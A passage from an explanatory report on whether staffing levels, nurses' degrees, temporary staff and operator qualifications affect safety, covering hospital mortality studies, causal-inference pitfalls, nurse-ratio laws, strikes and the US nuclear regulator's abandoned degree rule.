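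Comparing the countries would have been even less informative. Nurses had an average of 12.7 patients each in Spain and 5.2 in Norway, yet 1.3% of patients died in Spain and 1.5% in Norway. Every nurse surveyed in those two countries had a degree, so the estimate for education comes from the other seven countries.

Later studies have found similar results for degrees, but not always for workload. In *Association of hospital nursing and postsurgical sepsis*, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of nurses with degrees was associated with 6% lower odds of death. An additional patient per nurse was associated with only 2% higher odds, with an interval from no effect to 4% higher odds.

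Turi, Lasater and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Nursing Resources on Chronic Wound Management*, studied 34,113 older patients with chronic wounds, such as pressure ulcers, in 215 hospitals in New York and Illinois. They jointly estimated the effects of the share of registered nurses with degrees and the share of nursing staff who are registered nurses. Where the share of registered nurses with degrees was ten percentage points higher, patients had 8% lower odds of dying in hospital and 6% lower odds of dying within 30 days.

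A ten-percentage-point higher share of registered nurses was associated with 12% lower odds of dying in hospital, but almost no difference in deaths within 30 days (odds ratio 0.99, interval 0.94 to 1.05). It was also associated with stays about 9% shorter, so some patients may have died after leaving hospital, which would improve the in-hospital figure without preventing any deaths. The model also relied on a survey question about whether staffing was adequate, not a count of patients per nurse. Hospitals with a high share of registered nurses may therefore have had more of them per patient.

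### Why better-staffed hospitals might be safer anyway

A hospital that hires more nurses, or better-educated ones, probably differs in other ways too. *Surgical patients are at lower risk of death* reports that, in the 2003 data, the hospitals with more degree-educated nurses were larger, did more advanced surgery, were more often teaching hospitals and gave their nurses lighter workloads. The researchers had measured those differences and could adjust for them, but they had much less information on how good a hospital's managers were or how many doctors it had on its wards. In *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023) warn that studies of a single profession may overestimate its effect by leaving out the others.

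Differences between patients can distort the results even more. Juvé-Udina, Adamuz and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, studied 183,085 patients in eight Catalan hospitals. They divided the nursing hours available by the hours that patients needed, and found a 59% lower risk of death where this coverage exceeded 90% (risk ratio 0.41). This difference is far larger than the other estimates here, and the way they measured coverage may explain much of it. Sicker patients need more hours, so their coverage is lower even on the same ward. If a ward provides 3 hours per patient-day, a patient who needs 3 has full coverage and one who needs 6 has half, but the second patient was already more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, the type of and reason for admission, and the kind of ward and hospital, but they do not list patients'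 care needs among these adjustments.

The survey-based studies also risk the ecological fallacy, because they gave every patient in a hospital the same staffing figure.

### The same wards over time

Researchers have responded to these objections by comparing the same ward on different days. A ward's equipment, managers and usual kinds of patient change little from one day to the next, so they are unlikely to explain why more patients die after days with fewer nurses.

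In *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality*, Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues (2011) studied 197,961 admissions to 43 units of one large US teaching hospital. A commercial system that rates patients' needs set a target number of nursing hours for every eight-hour shift. The researchers counted a shift as understaffed if it fell at least 8 hours below the target, the equivalent of one missing nurse. About 16% of the 176,696 shifts were understaffed.

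Each understaffed shift a patient experienced was associated with a 2% higher risk of death (hazard ratio 1.02, interval 1.01 to 1.03). When the researchers counted only the previous six shifts, or two days, the figure rose to 5%, as would be expected if most of the harm from a shortage occurs soon afterwards. Shifts with unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges were associated with a 4% higher risk. Nurses had more to do on those shifts, but the roster was the same, so this result supports the view that time per patient matters.

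The hospital's overall mortality was 39% lower than expected from its patients' diagnoses, so understaffing was linked to deaths even in a hospital that was doing well. However, the study covered only one hospital, and the researchers could not tell which patients had asked not to be resuscitated. They acknowledge that such requests may affect staffing decisions as well as deaths.

Griffiths and colleagues took a similar approach with data from four English hospital trusts between 2015 and 2020. They found a hazard ratio of 1.08 for each day of low registered-nurse staffing. This is roughly in line with the US hazard ratio of 1.02 per shift, which compounds to about 1.06 over a day of three shifts. The comparison is only approximate because Needleman and colleagues measured shortages against patients' needs, while Griffiths and colleagues measured them against the ward's average.

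In the English data, days with low registered nurse staffing made up 45% of all patient-days. Registered nurses supplied 4.67 hours per patient on those days, only about 0.6 hours below the overall average, or about 12 hours across a ward of 20 patients. Days with too few support staff carried a 7% increase in risk, nearly the same as days with low registered nurse staffing.

Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, tested the link between understaffing and these outcomes in 77,289 admissions to 82 wards in nine Japanese hospitals. Hospitals in Japan must send the government staffing records for each ward. The researchers classed a stay as understaffed if its average nursing hours per patient-day fell below the ward's median for the year.

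The researchers then used propensity score matching to make the groups comparable. They estimated each patient's probability of being understaffed from their age, illness, hospital and other characteristics, and paired understaffed patients with adequately staffed patients who had a similar probability. Before matching, 3.3% of understaffed patients died, compared with 2.5% of the others. Among the 28,846 matched pairs, the figures were 3.1% and 2.8%, more than halving the gap. The remaining gap is about one additional death for every 300 understaffed patients. A separate regression found 22% higher odds of death, while the matched figures imply about 13%, so the size of the estimated effect depends on the method.

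Morioka and colleagues found no link between understaffed evening and night shifts and deaths (3.1% versus 3.0%). This is weak evidence that staffing matters less at night, because the two groups differed by only 0.18 nursing hours per patient in the evening and at night, compared with 0.54 during the day, and the interval for the odds ratio reached 1.15. Morioka and colleagues also cite a Swiss study that linked understaffed evening shifts to higher mortality, although it measured staffing differently.

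Comparing a ward with itself over time does not remove every confounder. Nursing hours per patient fall when a ward fills up, so doctors may also be overstretched on low-staffed days. Needleman and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients on the unit and still found the link. Griffiths and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for weekend admissions. Other biases would make low staffing look less harmful than it is. Managers may call in extra nurses when patients are unusually ill, or roster more people when many of them are novices. None of these studies assigned nurses at random. Staffing laws and strikes offer a different kind of test.

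### Temporary and senior staff

Managers who are short of nurses often fill the gap with temporary staff, who in England come from either the hospital's own "bank" or an outside agency. Griffiths and colleagues estimated that filling the gap with permanent registered nurses would lower the risk of death by 7.7%, while temporary registered nurses would lower it by 4.1%. Bank support staff would lower it as much as temporary registered nurses, but agency support staff would lower it by only 1.2%.

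The researchers calculated these figures by combining the benefit of avoiding a low-staffed day with the harm associated with a higher share of temporary staff, rather than by observing wards that tried each solution. They point out that this assumes both associations are causal. That assumption is more doubtful for temporary staff. If managers call in temporary nurses when several permanent ones are ill, or when a ward is already struggling, some of the deaths linked to temporary staff may have other causes.

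Earlier studies disagree about whether temporary nurses themselves make outcomes worse. According to Griffiths and colleagues, two US studies concluded that hospitals with many temporary nurses had worse outcomes because they were also poor places to work and had fewer staff. An earlier UK study found a higher risk on days with many temporary staff even after allowing for low staffing, which agrees with the newer English result. In either case, filling a shift with a temporary nurse seems better than leaving it unfilled.

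The evidence on seniority is weaker. When Griffiths and colleagues added only the share of senior registered nurses to their model of low staffing, a higher share was associated with a slightly lower risk of death (hazard ratio 0.99, interval 0.97 to 1.00). The association was no longer statistically significant when they also included temporary staff and senior support staff. Senior nurses also did not noticeably reduce the harm on low-staffed days.

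Pay band may be too crude a measure to detect the value of experience, since two nurses in the same band can have very different skills. Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues (2022), in *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service*, studied wards day by day in three hospitals of one trust, and Griffiths and colleagues cite it as finding that senior registered nurses were more productive. The 2003 Pennsylvania study found no link between nurses' years of experience and deaths, but it used one average for each hospital, which would not reveal a shift staffed entirely by beginners.

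### Why the studies disagree about credentials

Unlike most earlier researchers, Griffiths and colleagues found no link between deaths and the share of registered nurses. One likely reason is that their model already included shortages of registered nurses and of support staff.

Suppose a ward provides 5 hours of registered nursing and 3 hours of support per patient-day, so registered nurses supply 62.5% of the hours. Losing one registered-nurse hour lowers that share to 57%, but the model may already count that day as short of registered nurses. Adding one support hour instead lowers the share to 56%, even though patients receive more care. Once a model includes shortages of both registered nurses and support staff, adding the share may explain little more. The English result is therefore not evidence that hospitals can safely replace registered nurses with assistants, and Griffiths and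 colleagues caution against reading it that way.

The choice of outcome matters too. Griffiths and colleagues counted deaths within 30 days of admission, including those after discharge. Turi and colleagues also found no link between that measure and the share of registered nurses, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

The English study cannot show whether nurses' degrees affect safety, because its rosters recorded pay bands, not education. Comparing one day with another would also make any effect hard to detect, because the share of nurses with degrees changes slowly as hospitals hire and train people, whereas the number of nurses on a ward changes daily. *An Increase In The Number Of Nurses With Baccalaureate Degrees* (Kutney-Lee, Sloane and Aiken, 2013) linked a rise in that share to lower mortality after surgery in Pennsylvania. A hospital's permanent features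 cannot easily explain this link, but a hospital that is recruiting more graduates may also be improving in other ways.

Much of the evidence for nursing degrees also comes from one research group. Linda Aiken is an author of the Pennsylvania, European and chronic-wound studies, which all relied on surveys of nurses. *The impact of nurse staffing levels and nurse's education on patient mortality*, a Belgian study that collected data ward by ward, reports confirming the earlier findings on both staffing and education. More studies of that kind by other teams would make the case for degrees much stronger.

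### Firm and disputed findings

The link between too few nurses and more deaths is well established on general wards. Studies in several countries, using different definitions of a shortage, have found it both by comparing hospitals and by comparing the same ward at different times. Its size is less certain, and it may not extend to other outcomes. In *The Association Between Nurse Staffing and Conflict and Containment*, Woodnutt, Hall and colleagues (2025) reviewed 35 studies of psychiatric wards, which measured events such as aggression, self-harm and restraint. Of 44 analyses of staffing levels, nine linked more staff to fewer incidents, nine to more incidents, and 26 found no significant link. Most of the studies relied on incident reports, so extra staff may simply have recorded more incidents, and only six studies adjusted for differences between patients.

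Researchers still disagree about whether nurses' qualifications and seniority affect even patient deaths. Comparisons between hospitals consistently link nurses' degrees to fewer deaths, but researchers have rarely tested this link within the same wards or hospitals over time. The share of registered nurses seems to matter less once a study accounts for how many nurses and assistants were on duty. Seniority may well help, but studies that measure it by pay band or average years of experience have not found a reliable effect.

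## How can an effect of staffing be told from a mere correlation?

If organisations with more safety staff have fewer incidents, the staff may be preventing them, but the link could also come from a confounder, reverse causation, or selection (staff working where the danger was already lower or higher). Any of these three can create a link when staffing has no effect, or hide a real effect.

### Which way each explanation pushes the estimate

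Money, management and location are common confounders. A rich hospital can pay for more nurses and better equipment. A well-run hospital may keep its nurses longer and catch more drug errors. A city hospital may find it easier to recruit nurses and have more specialists nearby. These advantages raise staffing and lower deaths, so a comparison that ignores them makes nurses look more effective than they are. For this reason, Cook, Gaynor and colleagues expect comparisons between hospitals to overstate the benefit of extra nurses (*The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes*, 2010).

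The size of the error can be written down. Let $\beta$ be the true effect of one more unit of staffing on the incident rate, $\gamma$ the effect of one unit of the omitted factor, and $\delta$ the extra amount of that factor that organisations have for each extra unit of staffing. On average, a simple comparison then gives

$$\beta + \gamma\delta$$

In an invented example, one extra member of safety staff per 100 workers prevents 0.5 incidents per million hours, and an extra million dollars of equipment prevents 1. If organisations spend a million dollars more on equipment for each extra member of safety staff per 100 workers, comparing them by staffing alone gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 fewer incidents per million hours, which is three times the true effect of the staff.

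Selection often biases the comparison in the opposite direction, because managers tend to send the most staff to the most dangerous work. Cook and colleagues point out that hospital units with many nurses per patient can be expected to have high death rates, since their patients are the most ill. In the earlier example of organisations A and B, low-risk work produced 1 incident per million hours and high-risk work produced 8, so moving a tenth of the hours from low-risk to high-risk work adds 0.7 incidents per million hours. If each additional member of safety staff prevented 0.5 incidents per million hours but was accompanied by such a move, the comparison would show an increase of 0.2, and staff who prevent incidents would appear to cause them. The bias reverses if experienced people use their seniority to choose the easier work.

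Reverse causation also tends to make staff look useless or harmful, because organisations often hire after something goes wrong. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) combined records of data breaches with firms' job advertisements and found that firms increased their hiring of cybersecurity, public-relations and legal workers after a breach. An earlier version, *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), found that demand for cybersecurity workers rose in the quarters after the breach. Job advertisements show whom a firm wanted rather than who joined, but the direction is clear enough to make a simple comparison unreliable. A researcher who compared firms' current security staff with their breaches over the past five years could find more staff at the firms with more breaches, even if the staff were good at their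 jobs. AI developers also move people after incidents, as Anthropic did when it reassigned engineers.

Incidents can also drive staff away. If nurses resign after a series of deaths, the resulting low staffing will look like the cause of those deaths.

Counting staff before the period in which incidents are counted removes the simplest form of reverse causation, but not all of it. Suppose a firm with weak systems has a breach in 2023, hires security staff in 2024 and has another breach in 2025. The weak systems led to both the hiring and the second breach, even though the hiring came first. Adjusting for earlier breaches would help.

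### Using a causal diagram

A causal diagram shows what the researcher believes causes what. Each factor is a point, and an arrow from one factor to another means that changing the first would change the second. In a diagram of staffing and incidents, one arrow might run from staffing to the time available for each task, and another from that time to incidents. Budget has arrows to staffing and equipment, and equipment has an arrow to incidents. The danger of the work and the quality of management each have arrows to both staffing and incidents.

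The diagram helps researchers decide what to adjust for. They look for every route between staffing and incidents that starts with an arrow pointing into staffing, because such a route can produce a correlation even if staffing has no effect. Holding one factor on the route constant usually blocks it. Adjusting for either budget or equipment is enough to block the route that runs from staffing back to budget and then through equipment to incidents. The route through the danger of the work needs a separate adjustment. Researchers should not adjust for time per task, because that would be over-adjustment.

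Some adjustments create a link that did not exist. Imagine 50 well-staffed organisations and 50 short-staffed ones, where 10 in each group have had an incident, so staffing makes no difference. A regulator inspects every organisation that is short-staffed or has had an incident. That means all 50 short-staffed organisations, of which 20% had an incident, and 10 well-staffed ones, all of which did. A researcher who studied only inspected organisations would conclude that good staffing makes an incident five times as likely. In the diagram, arrows run to inspection from both staffing and incidents. Statisticians call such a factor a collider, and researchers should neither adjust for it nor use it to choose their sample.

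The data alone cannot show that the diagram is right, and they may not include every factor in it. Few researchers have a good measure of management quality, for example. The designs below are meant to deal with unmeasured factors.

### Comparing an organisation with itself, or with a match

If an organisation is compared with itself at different times, the characteristics that stay the same, measured or not, can't explain changes in its safety. Needleman and colleagues and Griffiths and colleagues made this kind of comparison with hospital wards.

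Cook and colleagues studied failure to rescue, the share of patients with a serious complication who die, in 294 Californian hospitals. In 2000–2002, hospitals with one more patient per nurse had a rate about 0.003 higher, or 2% of the average rate of 0.17. When the researchers instead related each hospital's change in staffing to its change in failure to rescue, the estimate was −0.0009, with a standard error of 0.0021. Permanent differences between hospitals may have produced the first result. Errors in the staffing data could also explain the lower second estimate, because staffing changes within a hospital are smaller than differences between hospitals, so errors make up a larger share of them.

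This design assumes that nothing else relevant changes when staffing does. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, a study of 138,133 patients on general wards, gives reason to doubt this. Assistant staffing that was either low or high relative to the ward's average was linked to more deaths. Extra assistants are unlikely to cause deaths, so a more plausible explanation is day-to-day selection, in which managers call in more assistants when patients are unusually ill or confused.

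Matching similar cases can balance only the characteristics that were recorded, so it assumes that these capture every important difference. In the Japanese study by Morioka and colleagues, 19.9% of patients whose care was understaffed had arrived by ambulance, compared with 15.8% of the others. After matching, the figures were 16.9% and 18.5%, a smaller difference in the opposite direction.

The matched comparison of deaths also left out about 14% of the understaffed patients, and matching narrowed the difference in staffing from 0.73 to 0.47 nursing hours per patient-day. Part of the fall in the mortality gap may therefore have come from the smaller difference in staffing rather than from removing confounders.

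### California's nurse-ratio law

A law that forces some organisations to hire provides a better comparison, because the organisations did not choose the change. California passed such a law in 1999, and it took effect in January 2004. Cook and colleagues treated the limit for general medical and surgical wards as five patients per nurse. Some hospitals already complied, while others had to make large changes.

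*Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* compares California with Pennsylvania and New Jersey in 2006. Because its staffing data are all from after the law, a difference between the states could have many other causes. Cook and colleagues had data from before and after the law, so they could compare changes. The table gives their averages for the hospitals furthest above and below the limit.

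| | More than 6 patients per nurse before the law | 4 or fewer before the law |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per nurse, 2000–2002 | 7.06 | 3.44 |
| Patients per nurse, 2005–2006 | 4.71 | 3.45 |
| Failure to rescue, 2000–2002 | 17.7% | 16.0% |
| Failure to rescue, 2005–2006 | 15.5% | 12.7% |

Failure to rescue fell by 2.2 percentage points in the hospitals that had to hire nurses, but by 3.3 points in hospitals where staffing hardly changed. The hospitals that gained nurses therefore improved by 1.1 points less than the others, a gap small enough to be chance. A researcher who looked only at the hospitals that had to hire, before and after the law, might have credited the law with their improvement.

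This calculation, called difference-in-differences, removes permanent differences between the groups and any trend they share. It assumes that without the law, both groups would have changed by the same amount, which researchers can partly check by comparing earlier trends. In California, neither group showed a clear trend between 2000 and 2002. The method cannot separate the law's effect from the effect of anything else that happened to only one group at the same time.

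Cook and colleagues' main analysis used an instrumental variable, something that changes staffing but has no other connection with the outcome. Their instrument was the distance between each hospital's staffing in 2000 and the legal requirement. They used this distance to predict how much each hospital's staffing would change, then tested whether the predicted changes were associated with changes in failure to rescue. Using only the predicted changes is meant to exclude those that hospitals made for their own reasons, such as having sicker patients.

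First, the instrument must change staffing. Here it did, since the distance from the legal limit predicted changes in staffing well. Cook and colleagues describe an earlier study by Evans and Kim, based on surges in admissions, where this was less certain. Hospitals may have met the surges with overtime, in which case patients per nurse might not have changed much.

An instrument must also affect patients only through staffing, and researchers can rarely prove this from the data. Nursing unions had warned that Californian hospitals might pay for nurses by cutting other staff and giving nurses their work. Cook and colleagues could not test directly whether this happened. If it did, the law both increased nursing staff and reduced other staff, and the estimate combines the two effects.

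A study of a nurse staffing law estimated that one more patient per nurse changed the failure-to-rescue rate by −0.0006, with a standard error of 0.0052, and concluded there was no evidence that the law made patients safer. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.011 to +0.010. This easily includes the 0.003 from the study's comparison between hospitals, so the study could not have ruled out an effect of that size.

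### Queensland's law, and why the answers differ

The Australian state of Queensland introduced minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in 27 public hospitals in July 2016. *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021), a presentation of the results, gives the standard for adult medical and surgical wards as an average of one nurse to four patients by day and one to seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients but did not have to meet the ratios. It used records of 231,902 patients from before the change and 257,253 from two years after it.

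The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.84 to 0.95). In the comparison hospitals the odds ratio was 1.07 (interval 0.97 to 1.17). Dividing 0.89 by 1.07 gives 0.83, so the odds of death in the ratio hospitals were about 17% lower than if they had followed the comparison hospitals' trend. If the two estimates are independent, the interval around 0.83 is roughly 0.74 to 0.93.

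McHugh and colleagues also related deaths to the staffing changes themselves, and found that one patient fewer per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.86 to 0.99). India Med Today's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions* reports that the ratio hospitals went from five patients per nurse to four, while the comparison hospitals stayed at six. A reduction of one patient per nurse would therefore explain less than half of the 17%. The rest could be due to other improvements in the ratio hospitals, or the 7% could be too low because the staffing data were poor. The staffing figures came from surveys that 32% of nurses answered before the law and 27% afterwards, and only 36 of the 55 hospitals had reliable measures.

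The two groups also started with different staffing. The study compared only two periods, so it cannot show whether their death rates were already diverging. Queensland Health, the department that introduced the ratios, helped fund the study.

The California and Queensland results are closer than they look. When both are expressed as the change in odds of death for each additional patient per nurse, California's interval runs from about 8% lower to 7% higher, and Queensland's from 1% to 16% higher. A true increase of 5% would fit both, although the comparison is rough because the studies measured different outcomes. In Queensland, McHugh and colleagues used death records to count deaths within 30 days, whereas in California, Cook and colleagues counted deaths in hospital among patients with certain complications.

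The laws may also have changed different things. *The Labor Market Effects of California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Law* (2013) confirms that nurse-to-patient ratios rose substantially on Californian medical and surgical units, but finds no effect on the total number of registered nurses or the hours they worked in the state's hospitals. Hospitals may have moved nurses from other units or duties, which may have improved care on the regulated units but worsened it elsewhere. Cook and colleagues' staffing hours also included administration and teaching, so they may not reflect time with patients. The state also had little power to enforce the law, because it could demand a plan from a hospital that broke the ratios but could not fine it.

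The comparison in California was also harder to make, because failure to rescue fell by about a fifth across all 294 hospitals. Many hospitals that already complied also hired more nurses, which reduced the contrast between them and the others. Cook and colleagues suggest that nurses may improve safety only when combined with other things that good hospitals do. That would be consistent with the Queensland result, since the ratios there supplemented an existing system for planning nurses' workloads, but neither study tested this explanation.

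### Strikes and parental leave

Strikes remove staff suddenly, on known dates. Gruber and Kleiner (2010), in *Do Strikes Kill?*, studied 50 nurses' strikes at 43 hospitals in New York State between 1983 and 2004. They compared patients admitted during a strike with those admitted to the same hospital at other times, and with patients at other hospitals in the region. The rate of death in hospital within ten days of admission was 0.36 percentage points higher during strikes, 19.4% above the usual rate of 1.86%. Readmissions rose by 6.5%, an estimate based on only 14 strikes. The journal version, Gruber and Kleiner (2012), gives slightly smaller increases of 18.3% and 5.7%.

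Gruber and Kleiner found no significant rise in deaths during the 20 days before a strike, which makes it less likely that a hospital's decline caused both the strike and the deaths. Healthier patients staying away also doesn't seem to explain the rise in deaths. Admissions fell by about 28% among both emergency patients and others, but the patients who came were similar in age, sex, income and severity of illness. Outcomes at nearby hospitals did not improve, as they might have if those hospitals had taken in the healthier patients. The increase in deaths was concentrated among patients whose conditions needed the most nursing, as one would expect if the missing nurses were the cause.

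Even so, the study measures the effect of a strike, not only of having fewer nurses. In 13 strikes, hospitals reportedly hired replacements and admissions did not fall noticeably, yet the death rate rose by 0.31 percentage points, nearly as much as the 0.35 in the other strikes. The replacements may have been too few or unfamiliar with the hospital, or the dispute itself may have disrupted care. Unfamiliarity would fit the English finding on temporary nurses.

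Denmark lost nurses because of a parental-leave programme, a cause that had little to do with hospitals. The programme began in 1994, according to NBER's *How Nurses Affect Health Care Delivery and Patient Health* (2017), and allowed any parent up to a year off work for each child aged eight or under. In *The Returns to Nursing* (2021), Friedrich and Hackmann combined the policy change with records linking workers to their employers. They found that nurse employment fell by 15% in hospitals and 10% in nursing homes, and that employers could not make up the loss.

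Friedrich and Hackmann report a large increase in 30-day readmissions among heart-attack patients but no evidence that hospital deaths rose. Deaths in nursing homes did rise, by 13% among people aged 85 and over according to a working-paper version, Friedrich and Hackmann (2017). Selection and reverse causation are less of a concern than in most ward studies because the ages of nurses' children are unlikely to depend on how ill their patients are. The main weakness is that other workers could take the leave too, so the estimates isolate the effect of nurses only if losing those workers did little harm to patients.

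### What a few organisations can show

To claim credibly that staffing changes incident rates, researchers need to know why staffing changed and have grounds to think that the reason did not affect incidents in another way. They need staffing data from before the incidents and a comparison group, preferably tracked over several earlier periods, to estimate what would have happened without the change. Organisations must also record incidents in the same way throughout. Cook and colleagues had to abandon an analysis of bedsores because the link with staffing reversed between the study's two periods, probably because well-staffed hospitals had started recording more of them.

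Most of these designs need many organisations. Suppose that two of four companies double their safety staff, and those two then have the largest falls in their incident rates. If staffing had no effect, and every pair of companies was equally likely to have expanded, this would happen by chance one time in six. With three of six companies the probability is 1 in 20, and with four of eight it is 1 in 70. Matching is also hard with four companies, because no two may be similar enough. An instrument such as distance from a legal limit would have only four values.

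Even with only a few organisations, researchers can compare teams, shifts or projects within each one if it keeps records for them all. Needleman and colleagues needed only one hospital because they had staffing records for every shift. An organisation that plans to give every team an extra reviewer, but can hire only a few at a time, could also draw lots to decide which teams get one first, then compare them with the teams still waiting. Drawing lots deals with confounding, selection and reverse causation, provided that the new reviewers do not also help the waiting teams and that incidents or near misses happen often enough to compare.

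Comparisons between teams cannot measure the effect of anything all the teams share, such as a central safety office's power to stop a launch. A handful of organisations can provide only case studies of that effect. A case study is more informative if it has a long record from before and after a change in the office's powers, especially if similar organisations without the change kept comparable records.

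## Do degree and experience requirements make nuclear plants and airlines safer?

After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent ten years considering whether to require senior reactor operators to have a degree, and decided not to. After an airline crash in 2009, the US Congress took 18 months to pass a law under which new co-pilots normally need 1,500 hours of flying experience. Neither decision allows as good a comparison as the nurse-ratio laws, because the nuclear rule never took effect and the airline rule applied to major and regional US airlines at the same time, leaving no similar group to compare them with.

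### How the NRC came to propose a degree rule

In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Human error was a major cause, and operators' academic qualifications became a major concern for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to its *Issue 134*. In 1980 the NRC told plants to include a shift technical adviser on every shift. The adviser needed a bachelor's degree or equivalent in science or engineering, and would help the shift supervisor understand what was happening in an accident.

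Much of the detailed history comes from Bishop, Cook, Purcell & Reynolds (1989), a law firm that wrote to the NRC on behalf of eight utilities opposed to a degree rule. The firm said the NRC regarded the adviser as a temporary measure while it decided how much to raise the operators' own qualifications.

A policy statement in October 1985 let plants either keep a separate adviser or give the job to one of the shift's senior operators, who are licensed to direct other operators. A senior operator who took on both roles needed a degree or a professional engineer's licence. Many plants preferred combining the roles because it saved one person per shift. These plants could therefore have more graduates among their senior operators and fewer people on duty.

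In January 1986 the NRC's commissioners asked their staff to draft a stricter rule. Anyone applying to become a senior operator after the start of 1991 would need a degree in engineering or physical science, and the NRC would no longer accept an equivalent. Existing senior operators would be exempt. Graduates already needed two years' experience at a nuclear plant, and under the draft at least one of those years would have to be at a similar commercial reactor running at more than 20% power. The formal proposal of December 1988 added an alternative only for shift supervisors. The NRC withdrew the whole proposal in August 1989.

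### The evidence for and against degrees

The NRC argued that operators with both an engineering education and experience running a reactor would respond better to complicated accidents. This is plausible, but the lawyers quote a 1984 draft in which NRC staff acknowledged that there was no empirical evidence on whether plant staff with degrees did better in emergencies than those without.

A peer panel that the NRC set up in 1981 recommended against a degree requirement. The panel warned that requiring a degree without evidence that the job needed one would probably make overall performance worse and so "impair public safety". It also reported that people with degrees did not necessarily perform better in other stressful jobs that demand constant vigilance.

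The panel's warning was also a prediction, but a plausible one. A degree rule would block the promotion of experienced operators who had not been to university. The graduates who replaced them might not stay, because engineers could easily find work without night shifts. In a 1988 survey by KMC, a consultancy, operating staff expected graduates to leave at much higher rates. Among licensed operators who already had technical degrees, those who thought the rule would reduce safety outnumbered those who thought it would improve safety by three to one. Their answers are more persuasive because they had less to lose from the rule than colleagues without degrees, but they were still predicting its effects.

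Two reports by Battelle, a research organisation, offered some support to each side. The first noted that people often assume that qualifications are linked to later job performance without demonstrating it. The second, in 1985, concluded that operators needed substantial college-level knowledge, but that they could acquire it through specialised training as well as through a degree. The lawyers emphasised that Battelle had not called for degrees, but its finding also implies that experience alone is not enough.

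The lawyers count 200 letters responding to the NRC's first public notice, 195 of them opposing the rule. The letters show how unpopular the rule was, but not whether it would have made plants safer.

The lawyers chose quotations that helped their clients. The NRC's account matches theirs on the 1985 options, the 1986 plan and the 1989 withdrawal, although it dates the 1985 policy statement to 28 October rather than 20 October. It does not mention the panel, the Battelle reports or the survey. The lawyers may have overstated their case when they reported that the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards rejected a degree requirement for shift supervisors in 1983. Their footnote attributes the quotation to "additional comments", a heading the committee usually uses in its letters for the views of individual members.

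When the NRC withdrew the rule, it issued a policy statement on education. The commissioners still believed that engineering knowledge on shift directly affected safety, but they now wanted the team as a whole to have it, rather than every senior operator. They wanted each shift to include licensed professionals who together had academic knowledge, training on that particular plant and substantial hands-on experience. The lawyers had argued for something similar, because they thought finding all of this in one person was unnecessary and very difficult.

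A mixed team lets experienced operators stay, which avoids the main danger the panel had identified. The commissioners believed that mixed teams were beneficial, according to the NRC's account. But the account cites no comparison of mixed shifts with others, so the evidence for the policy was about as weak as the evidence for the rule it replaced.

### Advisers and crews in practice

An adviser helps only if they are free to advise. NRC's *Issue 175* describes a 1993 review in which staff found that 20 of the 79 sites with a separate adviser only had that person on call. The staff doubted that someone on call could keep track of the state of the plant. Some plants also expected the adviser to lead the fire brigade or handle communications in an emergency, when the supervisor would most need advice. A study that recorded only whether each shift had an adviser would miss these differences.

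The NRC had similar worries about crew size. After Three Mile Island, it had set a minimum number of licensed operators for each site, but this rule did not cover the other people a plant needs in an emergency. Separate rules covered fire brigades and emergency staff. Several later events raised doubts about whether a minimum crew could do everything required of it.

An industry body surveyed 113 licence holders, and all 110 that replied said their staffing was adequate. But they were judging their own arrangements, and operators at some plants told the NRC in a separate survey that they were concerned about having enough people for certain complex events.

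The NRC then commissioned a study in which researchers took staff at seven facilities through specific accident scenarios. The plants had not used a systematic method to decide how many people they needed. Each plant formally required no more licensed operators than the legal minimum, although more people were usually on duty. Plants with reactors from the same supplier handled the same scenario in very different ways.

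The NRC decided that it did not have enough evidence to justify a new general rule, and closed the question in 1996. The researchers could tell from the scenarios whether a crew had too much to do at once, but they would have needed staffing and incident records from many plants to learn whether plants with larger crews had fewer incidents. They found that the plants were trying to cut costs, which might reduce staffing later. Staffing cuts would have let the NRC compare each plant's incidents before and after, provided that the plants did not cut maintenance at the same time.

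### What statistical studies of nuclear plants measured

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) funded statistical research into why some plants had better safety records than others. *An Initial Empirical Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Organization* (Olson, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1984) compared 42 plants using records from 1981. It combined reports of serious events, violations, unplanned shutdowns and inspectors' ratings into measures of regulatory compliance, human error, hardware failure and reliability.

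The researchers used a regression to adjust each plant's figures for its size, age, region, reactor type and supplier. They measured exposure to unplanned shutdowns as the hours in which one could have happened. Surry-1 and Indian Point-3 each had 13 unplanned shutdowns from causes other than human error, but Surry-1 had less than half the exposure, so its rate was more than twice as high.

A plant's region predicted its safety figures better than its size, age or reactor type did, and the researchers could not explain why. Inspectors in the NRC's regional offices may have applied the rules differently. If so, some of the violations and ratings reflected the inspectors as well as the plants.

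Olson and colleagues could not obtain the number of employees at each plant, which they considered crucial, but they did know how many supervisors had particular qualifications. The table shows how these supervisor counts correlate with two of the safety measures. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Supervisors at the plant | Fewer hardware failures | Link with human error |
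|---|---|---|
| Operations supervisors with engineering degrees | 0.25 | 0.08, not significant |
| Maintenance supervisors with engineering degrees | 0.26 | 0.05, not significant |
| Engineering supervisors with operating licences | 0.03, not significant | 0.26, fewer errors |

Degrees accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in hardware failures (the square of the correlation). They had no significant link with human error, the problem that had started the debate. Human error was lower where more engineering supervisors held operating licences, and these plants also complied better with regulations (a correlation of 0.42). This gives some support to the 1989 policy, because it suggests that engineering and operating knowledge work well together.

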